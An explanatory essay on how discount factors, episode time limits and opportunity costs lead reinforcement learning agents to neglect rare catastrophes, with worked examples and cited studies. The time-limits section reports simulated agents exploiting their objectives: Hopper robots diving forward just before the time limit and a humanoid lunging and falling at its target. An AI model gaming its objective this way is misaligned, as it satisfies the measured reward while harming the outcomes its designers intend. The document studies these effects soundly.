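# How discount factors in reinforcement learning lead agents to neglect rare catastrophes

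## What a reinforcement learning agent maximises, and what neglecting a catastrophe means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it for robots, game-playing programs and power systems, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training large language models. Most versions discount future rewards, so that a later reward counts for less than the same reward now. Such an agent may give almost no weight to an unlikely disaster far in the future, and may not give up even a small reward to avoid it. Discounting is the most obvious possible cause of this neglect, but there are others, and telling them apart requires knowing exactly what the agent maximises.

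### The decision problem

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state might be the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

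The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Since transitions are random, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The value function V(s) of a policy is its average, or expected, return from state s, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value. Because the agent judges policies only by their expected return, it is risk-neutral and is indifferent between a sure 10 and a coin flip for 20 or nothing.

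*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the agent's choice depends on the discount factor γ. The agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. At γ = 0.8 the delayed reward is worth 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.9 it is worth about 1.18, so the agent goes right in the same environment.

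The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The horizon is a rule of thumb, because rewards beyond it still count. The weight of a reward falls gradually, to half after 69 steps and to 37% after 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If the fraction is 1%, the horizon at γ = 0.99 is 459 steps.

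The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state, endless tasks with discounting, and endless tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. Agents usually train in episodes even when the real task has no end. An episode is a bounded run, after which the environment resets and no further reward counts.

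### Why designers discount

In a task without a natural end, such as routing internet packets or cooling a data centre, total reward can grow without limit, and we cannot use the totals to rank two policies if both are infinite. Discounting keeps the total finite. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, for example, no policy has a value above 1/(1−γ).

Discounting also makes the learned estimates converge. Many algorithms repeat the Bellman update, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The update replaces the current estimate for a state and action with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Chen and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge on the one correct set. At γ = 0.99, it takes at most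 459 rounds to cut the largest error to a hundredth of its size. At γ = 0.999, the same bound is about 4,600 rounds, and at γ = 1 the proof no longer applies.

Discounting also reduces noise. A reward far in the future depends on many random events in between, so an estimate that includes it varies widely from run to run. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to walk. They posed an undiscounted problem and used γ only to reduce this variance. But a γ below 1 also biases the estimate, because it amounts to ignoring any effect that arrives much more than 1/(1−γ) steps after the action. Collecting more data does not remove this bias.

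In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) found that, in random four-by-four grid worlds with few samples, an algorithm estimated values at γ = 0.99 more accurately if it trained with a lower γ. They also proved that, for a common learning rule, lowering γ is equivalent to penalising the square of the value estimates, provided the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. A state with a catastrophe some way ahead should have a large negative value, but the penalty shrinks that value towards zero along with the noise.

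The pressure to use a lower γ is even stronger with neural networks. In *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) raised γ gradually while a network learned Atari games. In the two games for which they show the effect, scores fell badly once γ passed about 0.99, and the network overestimated its future rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same trade-off between a long horizon and stable learning, and treats 0.99 as the default.

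The remaining reason concerns the world rather than the learning. Suppose that a process stops with probability 1−γ at every step. A reward k steps ahead then arrives with probability γᵏ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) calculates that an industrial process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years implies a γ of about 0.999998, an effective horizon of some 56 years. The default of 0.99 would imply that the plant has an expected life of about four days. This interpretation also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the process stops, which is false for a catastrophe that the agent can cause or prevent.

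### A preference or a training setting

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) distinguishes two roles for γ. If γ belongs to the task, the designers want to maximise the discounted return. If it belongs to the learner, they want to maximise the undiscounted total, and they discount because it helps training. In practice the two roles get mixed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) holds that γ should ideally come from the task, but observes that deep reinforcement learning is generally more stable with a lower γ, even when the objective contains no discount. According to Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, researchers typically fix or tune γ with little thought for its effect on the policy.

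The policy depends on the value of γ, though, whatever the reason for choosing it. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot on a line of positions from 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. A move from position x costs x+1, so the walk from 0 to the goal costs 15, after which there are no more costs. The robot can also push against the wall at 0 for ever, at a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the endless pushing has a discounted cost of 10 and the walk one of about 11.4. The best discounted policy is therefore to keep pushing, even though the undiscounted cost grows without limit. The effective horizon is ten steps, twice the length of the walk, so a horizon that covers the whole task does not guarantee that the best discounted policy will complete it.

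At γ = 0.95 the robot does walk to the goal, so raising γ solves the problem in this example. Naik and colleagues accept that every MDP has a critical value of γ above which the policy that maximises discounted reward also maximises average reward. But that value depends on how long actions take to have consequences in the environment, which nobody knows beforehand, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

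A fixed γ below 1 may sometimes describe what people want, since money now is usually worth more than money later and some processes end at random. However, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that nobody has established that a fixed γ is a suitable model of human preferences in general. The paper also constructs a set of preferences over paths along a cliff that no three-state MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce, even though none of these preferences is plainly irrational.

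### Three standards of neglect

Here, a catastrophe is an outcome, often irreversible, whose loss is very large compared with ordinary rewards. A precaution is an action that gives up some reward to make a catastrophe less likely. Whether an agent neglects catastrophes depends on the standard it is compared with. At least three standards are in use, and an agent can be neglectful by one but not by another.

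One standard is the undiscounted expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe times its size, regardless of when it happens. An agent neglects a catastrophe by this standard if it refuses a precaution that sacrifices less reward than the expected loss it would prevent. Georgiev and colleagues have a similar standard in mind when they ask engineers to optimise "truecost", the time, energy or money that a plan actually uses.

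Another is a limit on the probability of catastrophe over a whole deployment. If the hazard h is the probability of catastrophe per step, the chance of at least one in N steps is 1 − (1−h)ᴺ. A hazard of one in a million sounds small, but over a million steps it makes a catastrophe 63% likely, and to hold that figure to 1% the hazard has to be about one in a hundred million. The strictest limit is zero: Reinhardt and colleagues describe control problems in which the system has to stay within a safe set with probability 1. (Constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward while an expected cost stays under a limit, are one way to write such demands into the objective.)

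The words "whole deployment" matter because tests cover far fewer trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives the example of an evaluation of 1,000 queries before a deployment of 100,000. If a failure has probability ε per trial, the chance that it never occurs in m test trials but occurs at least once in N deployed trials is approximately e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)) (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). For those sample sizes and a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%, so a clean test result is weak evidence that an agent stays within the limit.

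The probability limit and the expected loss can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of losing 100 and another has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. The first has the lower expected loss, 2 compared with 5, but a 1% limit on the probability of a loss would rule it out and permit the second.

An agent's attitude to risk can also differ from that of the people it serves. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference between them, but almost any person would. In lottery experiments cited in the paper, between 56% and 81% of subjects were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction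 of outcomes, is one objective that takes this aversion into account.

This is the most contestable of the three standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that savers who avoid risk in every investment very probably end up with less for retirement, which is why financial advisers do not simply adopt their clients' aversion to risk. An older reply is that this aversion belongs in the utilities, and that maximising expected reward is no mistake if the reward for a ruinous loss already reflects how much people mind it. That seems right in principle, but writing such a reward function is hard to do.

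Current language models seem to be starting to differ from people in how they treat risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens. For GPT-5.6 the figure was 9.49, which the study counts as risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more cautious. All the gambles were at even odds, so the result doesn't show how these models treat a very small chance of a very large loss.

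### Rarity, and four other causes

A risk-neutral agent with accurate probabilities weights a disaster by its true probability, so rarity alone does not make the agent neglect it. A loss L with probability p, t steps ahead, contributes −p × γᵗ × L to the expected return. With γ = 1 this is −pL, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 counts as much as a certain loss of 10, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million. Discounting does not change this, because γᵗ depends only on the delay and shrinks a certain loss at step t by the same proportion as an unlikely one.

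Such an agent meets the expected-loss standard by construction. It can still exceed a limit on the probability of catastrophe, because it will take any risk whose expected rewards outweigh the expected loss, including the million-unit coin flip.

If rarity alone is not to blame, four candidates remain.

- Delay. The factor γᵗ can reduce a distant loss to almost nothing. Two small worked examples, a single delayed disaster and a hazard that recurs at every step, put figures on this.
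- The end of the episode. A loss that would fall after the reset counts for zero in training, even with γ = 1.
- The reward given up by caution. An agent may weight the disaster correctly and still find the precaution too expensive. By the expected-loss standard that is not neglect at all, though by the other two it may be.
- Scarcity in training data. An agent that has never met the disaster has no basis for estimating its probability or its size.

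Delay, the end of the episode and the reward lost through caution all affect how much a catastrophe counts in the agent's objective, so they would influence even an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment. The scarcity of catastrophes in training affects what the agent learns. It calls for different remedies, because multiplying a penalty by a thousand has no effect on training if the agent never incurs it.

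## Geometric discounting and the weight of a delayed or recurring disaster

Discounting with a fixed γ is called geometric discounting because the weights 1, γ, γ², … form a geometric sequence. Two hypothetical examples show how strongly it affects the weight of a disaster. In the first, the disaster happens once, after a known number of steps, and in the second, it can happen at any step.

### One disaster, 1,000 steps away

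Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now for a precaution that prevents a 1% chance of losing 10,000 units 1,000 steps later. Without discounting, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, a hundred times what the agent would give up. But at γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so the discounted expected loss is only about 0.0043. An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward would not take the precaution, even if it required giving up only 0.01 units.

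In general, if a precaution costs c now and removes a probability p of losing L after d steps, a discounting agent takes it only if

c < p × γᵈ × L.

At γ = 0.99, moving the disaster 69 steps further away halves the most reward the agent will give up to avoid it, just as halving its probability would. The agent in the example would give up 1 unit of reward to avoid a disaster up to 458 steps away. For it to do so when the disaster is 1,000 steps away, γ has to be above 0.9954, which is an effective horizon of about 218 steps. A horizon shorter than the distance to the disaster is enough because the undiscounted expected loss is so much larger than the reward given up. At 1,000 steps, the discounted expected loss is 36.8 with γ = 0.999 and 90.5 with γ = 0.9999, so the agent takes the precaution in both cases.

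The delay d in this rule is the time between the precaution and the disaster. If the precaution also reduced reward only after 1,000 steps, discounting would shrink both losses equally and would not affect the choice. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks with a single reward for success. If that reward always arrives at the same final step, γ does not affect how policies rank. But if the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, discounting favours policies that succeed early, even if they succeed less often. Suppose a rash policy succeeds 60% of the time after 10 steps and a careful one succeeds 90% of the time after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the rash policy is worth 0.54 and the careful one 0.33, so the agent accepts four times the risk of failure. The paper also calculates how high γ must be to keep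 this bias small. A γ of about 0.99999, which gives an effective horizon a hundred times as long as the task, is enough to limit the bias to one percentage point over 1,000 steps.

Discounting also favors delaying the precaution. If the precaution stays available until the last moment for the same loss of reward, the agent will put it off until then and still avoid the disaster. Neglect causes harm when only early action works, because by the time the disaster is close enough to affect the agent's choices, the agent is already in an irrecoverable state, one from which no sequence of actions avoids the catastrophe.

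This makes it hard to tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether discounting is the cause. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, trained agents to maintain six machine bearings over 8,000 steps. Without servicing, the bearings fail after 515 to 2,803 steps. The penalty is 1 per step for running a bearing, 25 for servicing one, and between 100 and 10,000 for a failure, depending on the experiment. One agent used deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0.99, it learned to do almost no servicing. All six bearings failed at every failure penalty up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 failed at 10,000. Raising γ to 0.999 changed little.

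Lee and colleagues suggest that most failures lie so far beyond the effective horizon that preventing them is worth almost nothing to the agent. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation and list others, including the exploration schedule and errors in the network's estimates. Their caution seems justified. A failed bearing has no running cost, so letting all six fail has a lower total cost than the planning algorithm's failure-free schedule unless the penalty exceeds about 6,900. Only the runs with a penalty of 10,000 therefore show neglect by the expected-loss standard. In those runs, the agent's total cost was about 66,900, compared with 49,200 for the planning algorithm.

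Even in those runs, discounting explains only why the agent would delay servicing, and its failure to service at all probably came from the learning. The agent could observe how much life each bearing had left and could service it at any step, so the best discounted policy was to wait until a bearing was about to fail and then service it. This costs 25 plus about 100 in discounted running costs and avoids an almost immediate loss of 10,000. An agent trained with another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, had only 1.2 failures on average at the same γ and penalty.

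### A small hazard at every step

In the second example, the agent chooses between two modes. The safe mode earns a reward of 1 per step forever. The fast mode earns 1+g per step, but after every step the agent has a probability h of losing all future reward. Deciding whether to run a machine above its rated speed is roughly this kind of choice.

The safe mode has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ). The value F of the fast mode is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of carrying on, which happens with probability 1−h:

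F = 1 + g + γ(1−h)F, so F = (1+g) / (1 − γ(1−h)).

The two modes are equally good when g equals

g* = γh / (1−γ).

The agent chooses the fast mode whenever the gain is larger than this threshold, which equals the expected loss per step from the catastrophe. The catastrophe takes away all the agent's future reward, which has a discounted value of γ/(1−γ) from the next step onwards, or 99 at γ = 0.99. With a hazard of 0.0001, the expected loss is 0.0001 × 99 = 0.0099 per step. A gain of 1% per step is slightly larger, so the agent chooses the fast mode.

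This choice is very bad in the long run. An agent in the fast mode has about a 37% chance of still running after 10,000 steps and a 0.7% chance after 50,000. Over 50,000 steps, its expected undiscounted reward is about 10,000, compared with 50,000 in the safe mode. The choice therefore fails the expected-loss standard and exceeds almost any limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Here are both examples at three values of γ, with h = 0.0001:

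| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Most the agent will pay to avoid the delayed disaster | Break-even gain g* | Undiscounted expected reward over 50,000 steps, fast mode at g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0043 | 0.99% | about 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36.8 | 9.99% | about 10,900 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 90.5 | 99.99% | about 19,900 |

The safe mode earns 50,000 in every row. A γ of 0.999 is enough to make the agent take the precaution against the delayed disaster. With the recurring disaster, however, even an agent with a γ of 0.9999 chooses the fast mode if it doubles the reward per step, although its expected total over 50,000 steps is then only about 20,000. Without discounting, the fast mode would have to earn about five times as much per step as the safe mode to be worth choosing over that many steps. If there is no last step, no finite increase in reward is enough, because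 the expected total is finite in the fast mode and unlimited in the safe mode.

The examples differ in what determines the size of the loss. In the delayed example, the loss is fixed at 10,000, and discounting matters only because the loss is far away. In the recurring example, the catastrophe can happen immediately, so delay need not reduce its weight. The agent loses the reward it would have earned afterward, and discounting limits the value of that reward to 1/(1−γ) times the reward per step, however long the future would have been.

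### Permanent losses

The same limit applies to any lasting harm. Damage that reduces reward by 1 at every step forever has a total discounted penalty of 100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent would rather cause it than take a single immediate penalty of 101 to avoid it. This is true even when the agent is certain that the damage will follow.

This is also why the robot described by Georgiev and colleagues pushes against a wall forever instead of walking five steps to its goal. They prove a more general result for problems in which every action has a certain outcome. If the agent can reach the goal but can also go round a loop that avoids it, then there are positive step costs and a discount factor for which the best discounted policy goes round the loop forever, at an infinite undiscounted cost. The proof uses the fact that an endless loop has a finite discounted cost. If one lap takes N steps and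 has a discounted cost of C, then all the laps together cost C/(1−γᴺ). One can then choose the step costs and γ so that every route to the goal costs more than this.

The theorem shows only that such costs exist for problems of this kind, and a particular problem may not have them. With the robot's costs, the best policy switches from pushing to walking at a γ of about 0.916, an effective horizon of 12 steps. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of γ might avoid the danger, but they regard discounting as a heuristic and recommend terminating at the goal or minimising the average cost per step instead. A γ that works for one task may also fail on the next because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes, for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

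### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Treating discounting as a constant chance of stopping also helps show why a hazard of one in ten thousand counts for so little. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two are exactly equivalent for every policy. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves like an undiscounted agent that has a 1% chance per step of losing everything, whatever it does, and can expect to last about 100 steps.

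For such an agent, the fast mode raises the chance of ending at each step from 1% to 1.0099%, which shortens its expected life from 100 steps to 99.02. It receives a reward of 1.01 on each of those steps, for a total of 100.01, so the fast mode comes out just ahead. The imaginary hazard is a hundred times as large as the real one at γ = 0.99 and ten times as large at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9999 the two are equal, so the fast mode halves the agent's expected life and must offer about twice as much reward per step to be attractive.

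Discounting can also make a safety target much weaker than it looks. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) train agents with a continuation probability α, which falls when an action violates a limit such as the maximum force on a joint. They multiply both the reward and the discount factor γ by α, so a violation reduces the weight of all later rewards. For safety, they require a minimum probability that the process is still going at a random time whose distribution depends on γ. As they point out, this measures survival averaged over a random horizon and does not guarantee safety at every moment.

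In the recurring-hazard example, if α is 1−h in the fast mode, the averaged survival probability at γ = 0.99 is 99%. The fast mode would therefore satisfy a requirement of 95%, even though it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 50,000 steps. At γ = 0.9999, the same behaviour has an averaged survival probability of 50%.

### More background danger, less prevention

Preventing one disaster is worth less to an agent that another disaster will probably destroy anyway. If b is the background hazard per step and h is the added risk, the break-even gain is (1−b)h/b. With h at 0.01%, doubling b from 1% to 2% lowers the break-even gain from 0.99% to 0.49%, so the agent will take the same added risk for about half the extra reward.

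Health economists have studied this effect in people. *Death, Tetanus and Aerobics* argues that the incentive to prevent one cause of death rises with the chance of surviving the others. A vaccination programme may therefore prevent more deaths than those from the disease it targets, because it also gives people more reason to guard against other causes of death.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a similar effect for human extinction. In their economic model, each person has a constant probability m of dying in each period, and humanity has a constant probability M of going extinct. Neither people nor society has any other reason to discount. A purely selfish person then has a discount factor of (1−M)(1−m). For someone who cares equally about later generations, births can make up for individual deaths, and if the population is constant the discount factor is 1−M.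 Nothing makes up for extinction, so M remains in the discount factor in every version of the model. When people believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

That conclusion is too broad, because it comes from the discount rate alone, in a model that contains no decision about prevention. Whether it holds depends on how a preventive measure changes the risk. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about existential risk, examines this in a model where each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if r is 20% and 0.5v if r is 2%, so in this case more danger means less reason to act. But halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v at any level of r.

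The pattern can even reverse if the danger is temporary. When the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, surviving the present century gives access to a long and safe future, which makes prevention very valuable. (The paper doubts that humanity is in this situation, but the logic is sound.)

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a measure will reduce the risk of extinction. These people can approve the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, which makes them more patient. A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed γ cannot do this, because its designers set the background hazard in advance and no action can change it. An agent with γ = 0.99 that made its environment perfectly safe would still act as if it had a 1% chance of ending at every step.

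### When the future really may end

Discounting can be defended on the grounds that the future is uncertain. An agent that may break down tomorrow should not make large sacrifices for rewards it will probably never collect. Fedus and colleagues even see a safety benefit in discounting, as a way to produce policies that perform well under risks that were absent from training.

The objection is correct if the background hazard is real and γ matches it. Suppose the machine in the recurring-hazard example has a 1% chance per step of being scrapped for unrelated reasons. It has practically no chance of running for 10,000 steps in either mode, so the fast mode's poor long-run survival hardly matters. With a 1% gain, the fast mode has the slightly higher undiscounted expected reward, so an agent that chooses it neglects nothing by the expected-loss standard.

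But γ seldom matches a real hazard. Designers who choose it to make training stable would match one only by luck. According to Fedus and colleagues, a single γ is right when the environment has one known, constant hazard, but an uncertain hazard calls for a different discount curve, such as a hyperbolic one. The usual 0.99 is also far too low for a long-lived system that makes frequent decisions, such as the industrial process with hourly control. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical work on optimal agents, accepts geometric discounting when γ is the probability of surviving each step, but objects that it introduces an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1−γ).

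The hazard must also be outside the agent's control, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) states explicitly. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which tells officials how to compare the costs and benefits of public projects over time, makes a similar distinction. Its allowance of 1% a year for catastrophic risk covers only risks such as natural disasters that are "not directly connected to the appraisal". An appraisal of a flood barrier should therefore count the reduction in flood risk as a benefit of the project and leave that risk out of the discount rate.

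Designers of a reinforcement learning agent should likewise represent a hazard that depends on the agent's actions in the transition probabilities, as with h in the recurring-hazard example, or in a discount that varies with the action, as in the method of Milosevic and colleagues. If they use a fixed γ instead, they assign the same risk to safe and dangerous policies, and the agent gains nothing by choosing the safe ones. If the training environment already simulates the hazard, lowering γ to account for it counts the hazard twice.

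Even when a process faces a real and unavoidable risk of ending, that risk justifies discounting only the losses that would end with it. A company might scrap a drilling robot next year, but a leak that the robot causes today could pollute the sea for decades. The chance that the robot will no longer be running is a good reason to discount its future output, but not the pollution, which would continue without it.

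## Finite episodes and the opportunity cost of caution

Even without discounting, the agent's return may omit a leak that outlasts the drilling robot, because the leak happens after the training episode has ended. An agent also becomes less careful as the end of an episode approaches, because with only a few steps left it has little future reward to lose.

### Losses after the last step

In an episode of T steps, the agent maximises the finite-horizon return

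G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1).

This sum has T terms, so any later reward has zero weight, even with γ = 1. Discounting with any γ above 0 only shrinks the weight. In the delayed-disaster example, giving up 1 unit of reward now prevents a 1% chance of losing 10,000 after 1,000 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 would take the precaution if the loss were 2.4 million. If training episodes last only 500 steps, the agent has no reason to take it however large the loss, because the return doesn't include anything after step 500.

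*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a task called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that the agent can never leave, and the agent loses 1 at every later step. With n steps left, jumping earns 1 − (n−1), which is positive only on the last step. The best policy in an episode of T steps is therefore to wait for T−1 steps and then jump. The jump is worthwhile because the episode ends before the losses begin, not because of discounting. In an endless version of the task, an agent with γ = 0.99 would value the jump at −98, and the jump would be worthwhile only with a γ below 0.5.

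Pardo and colleagues found something similar in the Hopper task, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. They trained agents in episodes of 300 steps. Agents that knew the remaining time learned to hop efficiently and then throw themselves forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

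An agent can do this only if it knows the time. Without that information, its best policy in the Last Moment problem is never to jump (unless the episode has only one step), and the Hopper agents without it did not learn the final dive. The time limit still influences an agent that cannot see the clock. If the learning algorithm treats the limit as a real ending, episodes seem to the agent to end at random, which acts like extra discounting. For example, an agent that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps sees a 1/T chance per step that the episode will end there. For T = 1,000, this cuts an effective horizon of 1,000 steps to about 500. Designers also have a reason to supply the clock, since it often improved performance in the 19 simulated control tasks that Pardo and colleagues tried.

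An objective can also end at an event instead of a fixed time, and an agent can exploit this without keeping track of time. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to reach a target, with an objective that depended only on how soon it arrived. The humanoid learned to lunge at the target at full speed and fall over on arrival. Enlarging the neural network from 4 layers to 32 raised the success rate from below 40% to 100%, but the humanoid still spent almost no time at the target because the objective ignored what happened after arrival. When the researchers required 32 consecutive steps at the target instead of one, the humanoid learned to slow down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there.

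### Estimating the value beyond the time limit

Many time limits are not part of the task. Designers may reset a walking robot every few hundred steps to vary its experience, even though they want it to keep walking. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues propose a fix that keeps training episodes short.

Most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they build on their own value estimates, as in the Bellman update. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the algorithm adjusts its estimate for the previous state towards

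r + γv(s′),

where v is the current value estimate. If the episode ended at that step, the algorithm normally uses r alone, which amounts to assuming that the rest of the future is worth nothing. With the repair, called partial-episode bootstrapping, it uses r alone only if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot has fallen. If time has simply run out, it keeps the term γv(s′). A robot in mid-dive at the time limit then receives the low value of a robot that is about to fall.

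With this change, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The change also helped a two-legged walker. In another task, agents trained on 50-step episodes to push a cube to one target after another. In 1,000-step tests, agents with the change reached far more targets than those without it.

Two experiments in small grids illustrate the mechanism. In the first, the agent could collect a reward of 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite corner, with a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that knew how many steps remained went to the closest goal if it could reach it in time, and otherwise stayed put. With the repair, the agent learned to head for the most rewarding goal even if three steps were not enough to reach it. In the second grid, agents learned from a store of past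 experience. A large store slowed learning badly because the frequency of time-outs changed as the agent improved. With the repair, the size of the store made almost no difference.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, confirmed the benefit with TD3, a different standard algorithm. The gains were largest for the two robots that most often survived until the time limit. The fix is now routine. Gymnasium, a library with a standard interface for training environments, reports "termination" (the task has ended) separately from "truncation" (time has run out). *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a newer library that does the same and also saves the last observation of each episode, so algorithms can still estimate its value after an automatic reset.

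Designers still have to decide whether the end of an episode is a termination or a truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing car going so fast at the finish line that it would crash just beyond it. If the end of the race is a termination, the agent can ignore the crash because it never happens. If it is a truncation, the agent drives more safely towards the end and finishes a little later. Termination is the right choice for a video game, but a real car would still crash after the race.

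The repair still does not give distant losses full weight, because v is itself discounted. The estimate also has to come from experience. The Hopper agent could learn how bad a fall is because robots fall often in early training. But if every 200-step episode starts from the same state, the agent never experiences a disaster that takes 1,000 steps to develop, so its estimates cannot reflect it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states, which would help here if some episodes began shortly before the disaster.

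Another option is to let episodes run past their nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how many extra steps n are needed to keep the omitted reward below a chosen tolerance. The omitted reward is at most r_max × γⁿ/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward or loss in one step. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, n is 459 if r_max is 1 and 1,375 if r_max is 10,000. The bound is valid only if r_max accounts for the loss from a catastrophe, so designers who set r_max from ordinary rewards would end episodes too early.

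Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, let the return continue across resets instead. Their robot arms receive a reward of −1 per step until they reach a target. If time runs out, the arm starts again from a new position with the same target, and the agent also loses reward for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. Because the penalties carry over past the time limit, designers can choose the limit purely to help learning. Vasan and colleagues found that this choice matters a lot. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but it can also leave the agent stuck in uninformative states.

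### What waiting costs and what destruction costs

An opportunity cost is the reward an agent gives up by choosing one option instead of another. It discourages caution, because an agent that waits or checks earns its rewards later. But if the reward function doesn't penalize self-destruction, opportunity cost is also the only thing that discourages the agent from destroying itself.

Let V be the value of carrying on with the task, which is at most r_max/(1−γ). If the agent pauses for k steps, it has the same future k steps later, so the pause reduces its expected return by (1−γᵏ)V. If the agent is destroyed and there is no penalty, it loses only V.

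Now suppose that a pause of k steps would remove a probability p of destruction. Pausing is worth γᵏV and going ahead is worth (1−p)V, so the agent pauses only if

p > 1 − γᵏ.

V cancels out, so the value of the future does not affect the decision. At γ = 0.99, the agent will pause for ten steps only if the chance of destruction is above 9.6%. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is about 1%, and at γ = 0.9999 about 0.1%. Designers cannot make such an agent more careful by multiplying all its rewards by ten, because the value lost by waiting rises by the same factor.

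A time limit has a similar effect without any discounting. If the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has n steps left, a ten-step pause forfeits 10, and removing a 1% chance of destruction saves n/100 on average. The pause is worthwhile only with more than 1,000 steps to go. Many simulated robots train in episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, so an agent facing this choice would never pause. Near the end of an episode, even certain destruction forfeits almost no reward. In a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that agents with a clock learned this decline accurately, and their estimates of future reward fell to zero at the time limit.

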